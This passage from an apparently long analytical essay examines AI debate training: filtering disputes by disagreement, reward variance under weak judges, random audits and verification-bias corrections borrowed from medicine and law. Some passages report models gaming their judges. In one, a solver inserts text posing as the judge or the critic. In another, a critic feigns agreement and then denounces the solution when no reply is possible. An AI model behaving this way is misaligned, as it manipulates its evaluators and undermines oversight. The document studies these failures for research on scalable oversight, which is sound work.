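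These gains give Shah's view some support, but in mathematics an answer key shows whether a discarded question was too easy or too hard. A developer who relies on AI debate usually has no answer key.

Some developers go further and reward agreement itself, by treating a model's most common answer as correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it, so they correctly earned no reward. Rewarding agreement can work for a while on small sets of questions, but in longer runs the model tends to converge on its own mistakes. In one case, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi find that a small amount of outside checking recovers most of the loss.

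### Why an even contest can teach the most

Discarding one-sided questions has the benefit of leaving those that give a stronger training signal. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and a debater wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), this variance sets a lower bound on the expected improvement from a training step. Under GRPO, which divides by the reward's standard deviation, the signal instead scales with the square root of p(1 − p), so it falls off more slowly on either side of one half.

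*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers all earn the same reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G. The last column of the table applies this to groups of eight:

| Chance of winning (p) | Variance, p(1 − p) | Square root | Chance that all eight rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 92% |

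In the Priest-Klein model of litigation, the disputes that reach trial are mostly close ones. If AI debate works the same way, filtering questions by disagreement would keep those with the most varied rewards and drop those where the winner is obvious.

### When the variation is only noise

A judge who tosses a coin also produces rewards with the maximum variance, and nobody can learn anything from them.

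Suppose one debater defends a true answer and the other a false one, the judge is right with probability q, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The honest debater's average reward is then q and the other's is 1 − q, a difference of 2q − 1. This advantage is 0.8 when the judge is right 90% of the time, but only 0.1 when the judge is right 55% of the time.

The smaller advantage is also harder to detect. After n verdicts, the honest side's win rate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For the win rate to differ from one half by two standard errors, the number of verdicts must be:

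n = 4 × q(1 − q)/(q − 0.5)²

| Judge is right (q) | Advantage of honesty (2q − 1) | Share of reward variance that reflects the truth | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | about 2 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% | 21 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 96 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 1% | 396 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.04% | 9,996 |

By this formula, which is only approximate for very small numbers of verdicts, a judge who is right 55% of the time needs about 176 times as many verdicts as one who is right 90% of the time. The third column assumes that a debater is equally likely to be on the true or the false side, so the debater wins half its debates in every row and the variance is always 0.25. The share of that variance due to whether the debater is right is (2q − 1)², which falls from 64% with a 90% judge to 1% with a 55% judge.

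A filter that selects close disputes can raise the variance of the rewards while lowering the information in them. The net effect depends on why the disputes are close. When a half-trained model gives the right answer half the time, a 50% win rate is ideal for learning if the judge can tell which answers are right, but useless if it can't.

### Does noise only slow learning down?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a more optimistic view of weak judges. They analyse GRPO with a judge who accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, and find that the direction of learning depends on one number:

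J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If the judge is equally reliable on both kinds of answer, J is 2q − 1, the advantage of honesty in the table. In their model, the share of wrong answers, w, changes at the rate:

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and noise affects only how long that takes. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on programming problems with artificial noise, Rad and colleagues found that learning reversed at about J = 0.

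The formula describes the average course of training and leaves out chance. Going from a 90% judge to a 55% judge makes J eight times smaller. This slows the average movement, but by less than the factor of 176 for detecting that movement reliably. Slower learning is also a loss if the developer can't train for longer. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' models scored 20.8 with clean rewards but between 14.6 and 16.0 when J was 0.3.

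Other experiments show some tolerance of random noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that a model's peak score on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker made 5% errors in each direction and 0.869 with 30% errors. But the peak was 0.781 even with 50% errors, where the reward carries no information. The model could therefore probably do much of the task already.

Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies by model. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, one model still did well when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, while another collapsed at 30%. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, and only judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Rad and colleagues' theoretical model would predict improvement with both groups of judges if their errors were random. A judge that is more accurate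 than chance may therefore not be good enough for training.

### Errors that debaters can learn

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers with the trigger "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

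The speeding example shows why this matters for filtered disputes. The true limit is 30 mph but the judge believes it is 40, and the debaters know this. Across the four speeds at which the debaters disagreed, the judge was wrong in 557 disputes and right in another 557. Every error concerned a driver below 40, so the verdicts were not random even though the judge's accuracy was 50%. Debaters trained on these verdicts would learn to apply a limit of 40.

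For drivers between 30 and 40 mph, J is −1, so training on the few disputes that reach the judge moves the debaters away from the truth. A developer can't distinguish this from harmless noise using overall accuracy on disputed questions, and would have to check whether the judge makes the same mistake each time it sees the same kind of question.

### Training on close comparisons

Research on preference data offers some evidence about how close verdicts affect a model. Developers often use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A pair of nearly equal answers resembles a close dispute.

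Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided a large set of rated answer pairs into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings. They trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the difference, the more slowly the model learned and the worse it performed. About half of the pairs in the full set differed by less than one point, so dropping close pairs would discard much of the data.

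Pang and colleagues first trained on the clear pairs with DPO, then had the model imitate the preferred answer in the close pairs and ignore the rejected one. This worked better than using DPO throughout. The method suits pairs in which both answers are fairly good. But in a close debate, one answer may be false, and if the judge is guessing, the model would be trained to imitate the false answer half the time.

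Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, defined difficulty differently. They trained models on half of the data and called a pair in the other half difficult if those models predicted the preference badly. Including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%, and leaving them out improved on standard DPO by 9 to 16%. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

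Gao and colleagues doubt that mislabelled pairs explain the harm, because reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help. But reversal would help only if most of those labels were wrong. If the raters had been guessing, about half the labels would be wrong both before and after the reversal. So the test doesn't rule out the kind of noise a judge of close disputes would produce.

By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends training on the pairs that the model can hardly tell apart. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a pair that is hard for the model can still teach it something if the right preference is clear, whereas the label is unreliable if the rater also finds the pair hard. Disputes that survive because nobody can predict the verdict are more likely to have unreliable labels. These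 studies are only a rough guide to debate, however, since they mostly measured how highly an AI evaluator rated chat answers, not whether the answers were true.

### A judge who scores every solution

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment used debate to train a model without a filter on disagreement. The model played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model it judged started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

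Kenton and colleagues also trained the model without Bob, and with an answer key in place of the judge, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect rewards.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

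They consider the course of training more important than the two-point difference. Without Bob, Alice began inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near the peak is safer than one that passes it and declines.

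Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because only half of each batch trained Alice.

Bob's behaviour shows how a reward can train a critic to stop agreeing. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. His reward was 1 minus Alice's, so when he confirmed a correct solution, whatever the judge then gave her was subtracted from his reward. In preliminary experiments that allowed draws, training did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. This is weak evidence against Kosoy's view that draws are harmless, though a critic who can draw is in a different position from a debater who gives the same answer as the other debater.

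### Keeping the contest balanced without a filter

In free-choice debate, a side that expects to lose can switch to the other answer, which removes many one-sided disputes. Alice had no such option in Kenton and colleagues' setup, where she proposed a solution and Bob critiqued it. In their first experiments, Bob won on almost every problem. He wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge found length convincing. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They also think Bob benefits from moving second, because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any critique he might make.

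The variance formula suggests one reason this is so harmful. If Alice wins 1% of the time whatever she writes, the variance of her reward is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at a 50% win rate, and most groups of solutions earn identical rewards. She has almost nothing to learn from, even though the judge rules on everything.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising Bob for going over. This kept training stable, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues accept some bad behaviour from Bob because users will only see Alice's first answer.

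They contrast their results with a concurrent project by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there as well, but the judge became much worse. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

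Rad and colleagues' J can explain how a solver improves under such a judge. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is only 35%, but J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.15, so correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues' main comparison used a single random seed.

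The two projects differ in too many ways for us to conclude that the word limit alone kept Kenton and colleagues' judge reliable. Kenton and colleagues note that the other team's model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and suspect that the team restricted the model's reasoning for this reason.

Wells and colleagues gave the debaters the roles of solver and critic partly because of the problem abramdemski raised. When both debaters were free to propose a solution, they often proposed essentially the same one. They then agreed if the rules allowed it. If the rules forbade agreement, they argued about superficial details, so the debate produced a verdict without a real dispute.

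If Alice, the solver, is right 75% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, she should win 75% of the time against Bob, the critic. An even win rate is therefore the wrong target, since it would mean the judge was rejecting many correct solutions. A steady win rate is also hard to interpret, because both sides may be improving at the same pace. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice kept improving until training was about 40% complete, and Bob until about 25%.

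In another experiment, the judge compared two of the model's solutions to the same problem and chose a winner. The winner earned 1 and the loser earned 0, so by design half of all solutions won and the rewards had the greatest possible variance overall. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

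Finally, some questions may provide no training signal even when the judge rules on every solution. If the model makes the same mistake in all its attempts at a problem and the judge rejects them all, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem under a method like GRPO. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training can't create a correct answer that the model never gives. The rejections would still show the developer that the model is getting the question wrong, which a filter on disagreement would have hidden.

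## Random audits and reweighting

A developer who calls on the judge only when the debaters disagree can still learn about the questions on which they agree by checking some of them. This works if the developer picks those questions at random and the checker can recognise a wrong answer that both debaters accepted.

### Checking a random sample

In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, the debaters agree on 9,000 and share a wrong answer on 300 of those. Suppose the developer sends a random 5% of the agreed questions, or 450, to a checker who recognises every wrong answer, such as a team of experts with far more time than the judge. The checker will find about 15 wrong answers. Each audited question represents 20 agreed questions, so the developer estimates that 15 × 20 = 300 agreed answers are wrong.

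Another random sample might contain 10 wrong answers, or 20. The standard deviation of the count is:

√(450 × 1/30 × 29/30 × 0.95) ≈ 3.7

The factor of 0.95 reflects that the audit has already covered 5% of the questions. Two standard deviations are about 7.4 wrong answers in the sample, or about 150 in the full set.

| Share of agreed questions audited | Questions checked | Wrong answers found, on average | Estimated wrong answers |
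|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | Anything from 0 to 9,000 |
| 5% | 450 | 15 | 300, plus or minus 150 |
| 10% | 900 | 30 | 300, plus or minus 100 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 60 | 300, plus or minus 70 |

Even the smallest of these audits would reveal a large change. If the debaters shared 900 wrong answers instead of 300, the experts would find about 45 instead of 15. If they found none in 450 checks, the developer could be fairly confident that no more than about 60 of the 9,000 were wrong. (The usual rule of thumb for the highest plausible error rate is three divided by the number of checks.)

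The judge can also rule on the same 450 questions, which gives the missing term in the equation for judge accuracy. In the example, the judge would be right on about 415, or 92%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. But only 15 of the 450 answers are wrong, and this judge would reject one or two of those. The audit therefore gives a good estimate of the judge's overall accuracy but a poor estimate of its ability to catch shared mistakes.

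The developer should draw the audit sample after the debaters have answered, because debaters who could tell which questions would be audited might answer those differently.

### Weighting each question by its chance of a check

A developer may prefer to check suspicious answers more often than others. The raw results then exaggerate the error rate, but inverse-probability weighting can correct them:

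Estimated number of wrong answers = Σ (wᵢ/pᵢ)

The sum covers every checked question, where wᵢ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and pᵢ is the chance that the question would be checked. A wrong answer that had a one in four chance of being checked counts as four wrong answers. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, trace the medical version of this method to the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. The importance sampling that Shah suggested for debate training uses the same arithmetic.

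Suppose the developer knows the right answers to all 1,000 disputed questions and divides the agreed ones by how confident the debaters sounded:

| Questions | Number | Chance of a check | Checked | Wrong answers found | Weight | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 350 | 1 | 350 |
| Agreed, debaters hesitant | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 45 | 4 | 180 |
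| Agreed, debaters confident | 8,000 | 2.5% | 200 | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | – | 1,450 | 398 | – | 650 |

Without weights, the developer would see 398 errors in 1,450 checks and conclude that the system is wrong 27% of the time. The weighted estimate is 650 errors in 10,000, or 6.5%, which is correct.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. One more error among the confident answers would add 40 to the estimated total. The margin of error for the agreed questions is about 140, only slightly smaller than the 150 from a simple random audit of the same size.

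The method fails if some questions have no chance of being checked. If the developer never audited the confident answers, no checked question could represent them, and the estimate would be 530, with no sign in the results that 120 errors were missing. Checking more of the hesitant answers wouldn't help, because the confident ones may have a different error rate.

### Verification bias in medical tests

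Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test. They usually do a biopsy only if the test result is abnormal, so they rarely learn which patients with normal results are ill. This causes an error that statisticians call verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer:

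| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each row to everyone in that row. This lowers sensitivity to 67 out of 117, or 57%, and raises specificity to 91%.

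The same effect can appear in real data. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a breast cancer test, the correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86% and left specificity almost unchanged.

In AI debate, disagreement corresponds to the abnormal scan. Suppose one debater is wrong in 500 of the 1,000 disputes and in the 300 cases where both debaters give the same wrong answer. A developer who checked only disputes would think that disagreement exposes all of this debater's errors, when it exposes 500 of 800, or 63%. With the 5% audit, the developer would estimate the share at between 53% and 77%.

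Begg and Greenes assumed that, among patients with the same test result, who gets a biopsy is unrelated to who has the disease. Statisticians call this "missing at random". If doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, cancer would be more common among them than among the other 360, and the correction would overestimate how many cancers the scans missed. The same would happen if a developer audited the agreed answers that looked odd and treated them as typical. Auditing agreed answers at random satisfies the assumption by design.

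When several recorded facts influence who gets checked, the correction can use all of them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests. A developer could similarly group questions by topic and by the debaters' stated confidence.

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can be very unstable. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans:

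| Cancers found in 40 biopsies | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

They found the same weakness in published research. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced this to 70%. The estimate from a heart disease study with 32 missed cases was much steadier. If that study had found 25 or 40 missed cases instead, its sensitivity of 65% would have changed by about three points.

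Their simulations also suggest that which cases are checked can matter more than how many. They simulated 5,000 patients and measured how well a test separates the sick from the healthy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and the true value was 0.75. When they checked 10% of patients, spread fairly evenly over all test results, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.68 and 0.82. When they checked 60% of patients but almost none with low results, the range was 0.55 to 0.82. By analogy, a developer who judges every dispute but almost no agreed questions could be worse informed than one who makes far fewer checks spread over both.

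In discrepancy analysis, laboratories compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only where the two disagree, which is equivalent to judging only disputed questions. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, experts typically advise against this method because it produces biased estimates. Microbiology guidance in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives it as an example of how bias arises.

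Suppose the two tests agree on 900 of 1,000 samples, and the third test matches the new one in 60 of the 100 disagreements. The new test now appears to be right on 960 samples. If both tests were wrong on 40 of the 900, the new test was right on only 920. The third test can raise the new test's score but never lower it, because it is run only on samples where the first two disagree.

### Selective labels in bail decisions

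Sometimes the person who decides which cases have an observed outcome knows more than the records show. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. In one of their examples, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them on bail. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file, so two defendants with identical files may not be equally risky. This violates the missing-at-random assumption, and weights based on the files can't correct for it.

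Their solution, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them fail to return.
2. A computer program ranks those 90 by risk and picks the 10 riskiest for detention.
3. If 5 of those 10 are among the 12 who failed to return, the program would have released 80 people with 7 failures.
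4. A stricter judge who releases 80 of 100 similar defendants has 10 failures, so the program does better than this judge.

The comparison is fair only if cases reach the judges at random. It also provides no evidence about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

A developer could assign questions at random to several pairs of debaters. Disputes from the pair that disagrees most often would show what other pairs miss when they agree. An error that no pair contests would stay hidden, so this method can supplement a random audit but not replace it.

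### A few human labels and many model labels

Expert checks are expensive, but an AI model can label every agreed answer cheaply. Its labels will contain errors, and a small random sample of human labels can correct for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this prediction-powered inference. For the agreed questions, the estimate is:

Wrong answers = model's flags + 9,000 × (share wrong in the human sample − share the model flagged in that sample)

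Suppose the model flags 260 of the 9,000 answers as wrong. In the random sample of 450, it flags 13 and the experts find 15. The difference of 2 in 450 corresponds to 40 in 9,000, so the estimated number of wrong answers is 260 + 40 = 300.

If the model catches 240 of the 300 wrong answers and flags 20 right ones, the margin shrinks from about 150 to about 80. The experts alone would need to check about 1,400 questions to get the same margin.

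A poor model can make the margin slightly wider than it would be without the model. If the model wrongly flagged 260 right answers instead of 20, the margin would be about 155. A later version of the method, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, avoids this by giving a weak model's labels less weight, which would reduce the margin to about 120. Zrnic and Candès (2024) direct most of the human checks to cases where the model is unsure, then correct the resulting bias with inverse-probability weights.

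All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the experts and the model miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low, and its margin of error may be misleadingly narrow.

### Test trials chosen by the parties

When many people sue the same company, American courts can bring their cases before one judge for the stages before trial, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. The judge may then arrange a few test trials, known as bellwether trials, to help show what the other claims, often thousands of them, are worth. In *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs*, Helland and Yun (2025) estimate from 1992–2017 data that test trials increase the number of cases resolved by 13% to 25%. Many people's settlements may therefore depend on which cases the court tries.

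In the 1990s, more than 3,000 people sued Chevron, claiming that their Houston neighbourhood stood on an old waste pit for crude oil. The trial court planned to try 30 claims, 15 chosen by each side, and use the results to decide Chevron's liability to everyone. An appeals court let the 30 trials go ahead, but ruled that their results could not affect the other claims unless the sample was random and large enough to be reliable. Parker (1997), writing for the court in *In re Chevron U.S.A., Inc.*, said that the plan would simply try the 15 "best" and 15 "worst" cases. A second judge agreed that the plan was flawed, but doubted that even a representative sample should bind people whose cases nobody had tried.

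Song (2025) notes in *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)* that picking extremes can estimate an average better than random sampling when values are spread evenly around the middle, because the highest and lowest then balance out. But an injury claim can't be worth less than zero and has no clear upper limit, so a few claims are worth far more than the rest.

Suppose 60 of 100 claims are worth nothing, 30 are worth $50,000, 9 are worth $200,000 and one is worth $2 million. The average is $53,000. If the plaintiffs pick the $2 million claim for trial and the defendant picks a worthless one, the two trials average $1 million. A small random sample can also be far off, since a sample of ten would miss the largest claim 90% of the time. But random selection doesn't favour either side, and the court can work out how large the error is likely to be.

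The parties also misjudge their own cases. Song describes the litigation over faulty General Motors ignition switches, in which about 3,000 people sued. The plaintiffs' lawyers picked the first test cases. One collapsed because the plaintiff had lied under oath, and in the next the plaintiff failed to prove that the switch had caused the accident. The lead lawyer then settled most of the remaining claims based on these two results, although both depended on facts specific to those plaintiffs.

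There is little direct evidence on how party selection changes a sample. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Brown, Holian and Ghosh that compared the parties' choices with what random selection would produce. The plaintiffs' choices differed significantly from a random sample, but the defendants' did not. Cohen and colleagues caution that these results come from a single litigation.

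They also propose a way to get a representative sample from two opponents. One side divides the cases into groups and the other picks one case from each. With 15 cases and three trials, the steps are:

1. The plaintiffs form one group of three cases and two groups of five, leaving two cases out.
2. They know the defendant will pick the weakest case in each group, so they put their three strongest cases together, then the next five, then the next five.
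3. The defendant picks the third, eighth and thirteenth strongest cases.

The three cases are the middle ones in the top, middle and bottom thirds of the ranking. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other sample of three, random or not, reflects the ranking better. The sample may still give a wrong estimate of the cases' average value, because the method uses only their order.

The method relies on both debaters knowing how the cases rank. It might help a developer choose which disputes to judge when it can afford to judge only some of them. It can't find shared mistakes among the agreed questions, because debaters who both believe a wrong answer would rank it among the right ones.

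### When the judge chooses what to verify

A judge who can check a few facts during a debate is also sampling, and may choose a poor sample. One experiment tested this with 106 questions about three fictional worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could read a description of the world. The judge could not, but could pick statements from the debate and ask another copy of the model, called the oracle, whether the description supported them.

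The table gives the share of debates in which the judge sided with the dishonest debater:

| Checks allowed | Larger judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | Smaller judge (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Both judges made more mistakes with one, two or five checks than with none. The last row covers only 39 debates, while the others cover 318 each, so the true rate with 20 checks could be as high as 7% or 8%.

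In about 80% of the debates that the smaller judge got right without checks but wrong with them, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater. When the oracle confirmed the statement, the judge trusted that debater's whole case.

For the larger judge, about 60% of such reversals came from the oracle. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The oracle answered no, which made the honest debater appear to be lying. It should have replied that the text did not address the point, because the description confirmed the payment but didn't mention a dispute.

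A more careful oracle would prevent many of the larger judge's reversals, so those reversals are better evidence about this set-up than about verification in general. The smaller judge's mistake is harder to prevent by changing the set-up. One true statement is poor evidence for a whole argument, especially if the debater included it because it was easy to confirm.

### When the checker misses the error

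The main objection to audits is that the experts checking the answers may be fooled too. If they miss 90% of the wrong agreed answers, they will find one or two in the sample of 450 instead of 15, and the developer's estimate will fall from 300 to about 30. The margin of error accounts for random sampling but not for the experts' mistakes, so its upper limit would be only about 80 wrong answers.

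A checker can also reject right answers. If the judge in the 10,000-question example checked the 9,000 agreed answers, it would flag 465 of them (5.17%), and most of the flagged answers would be right.

Statisticians can correct for an imperfect checker if they know how often it makes each kind of mistake. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists seven such methods. The simplest correction is:

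Share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For this judge, the formula gives (5.17% − 5%) ÷ (10% − 5%), or 3.3%, which corresponds to 300 answers, the correct number. But if the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 4.5%, the estimate would be about 1,090, and at 5.2% it would be negative. The correction is reliable only for a checker that already separates right from wrong answers fairly well.

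To measure the catch rate, a developer can plant errors among the answers that go to the checker. These may be much easier to spot than real agreed errors, which two debaters have already missed. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the planted errors but only 10% of the real ones. The developer would divide the estimate of 30 by 0.9, get 33, and wrongly believe that the new estimate accounted for the errors the checker missed. A better test would first show the planted answers to the debaters and keep only those that both accept.

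Using questions with known answers avoids the need to invent errors, but these tend to be questions that people can check, and debate is meant for questions they can't. A model may also have seen the answers in training. Questions that will be answered later, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run yet, are closer to the real task, but the developer has to wait for the answers.

Real mistakes that debaters shared are probably the best material for testing a checker. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, an answer key identifies every wrong solution that the critics endorsed. A developer could give these solutions to a checker without the key and count how many it catches. Since those critics mostly adopted the proposer's misreading, a checker might do better if it works out its own answer before seeing the debaters' answer.

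Two checkers who work separately can also reveal how much each one misses. If one finds 10 wrong answers, the other finds 9, and 6 are on both lists, the second checker has caught 6 of the first one's 10. That suggests the second checker catches 60% of errors, for a total of 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 wrong answers. The calculation assumes that the two miss errors independently. If both overlook the same difficult ones, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low.
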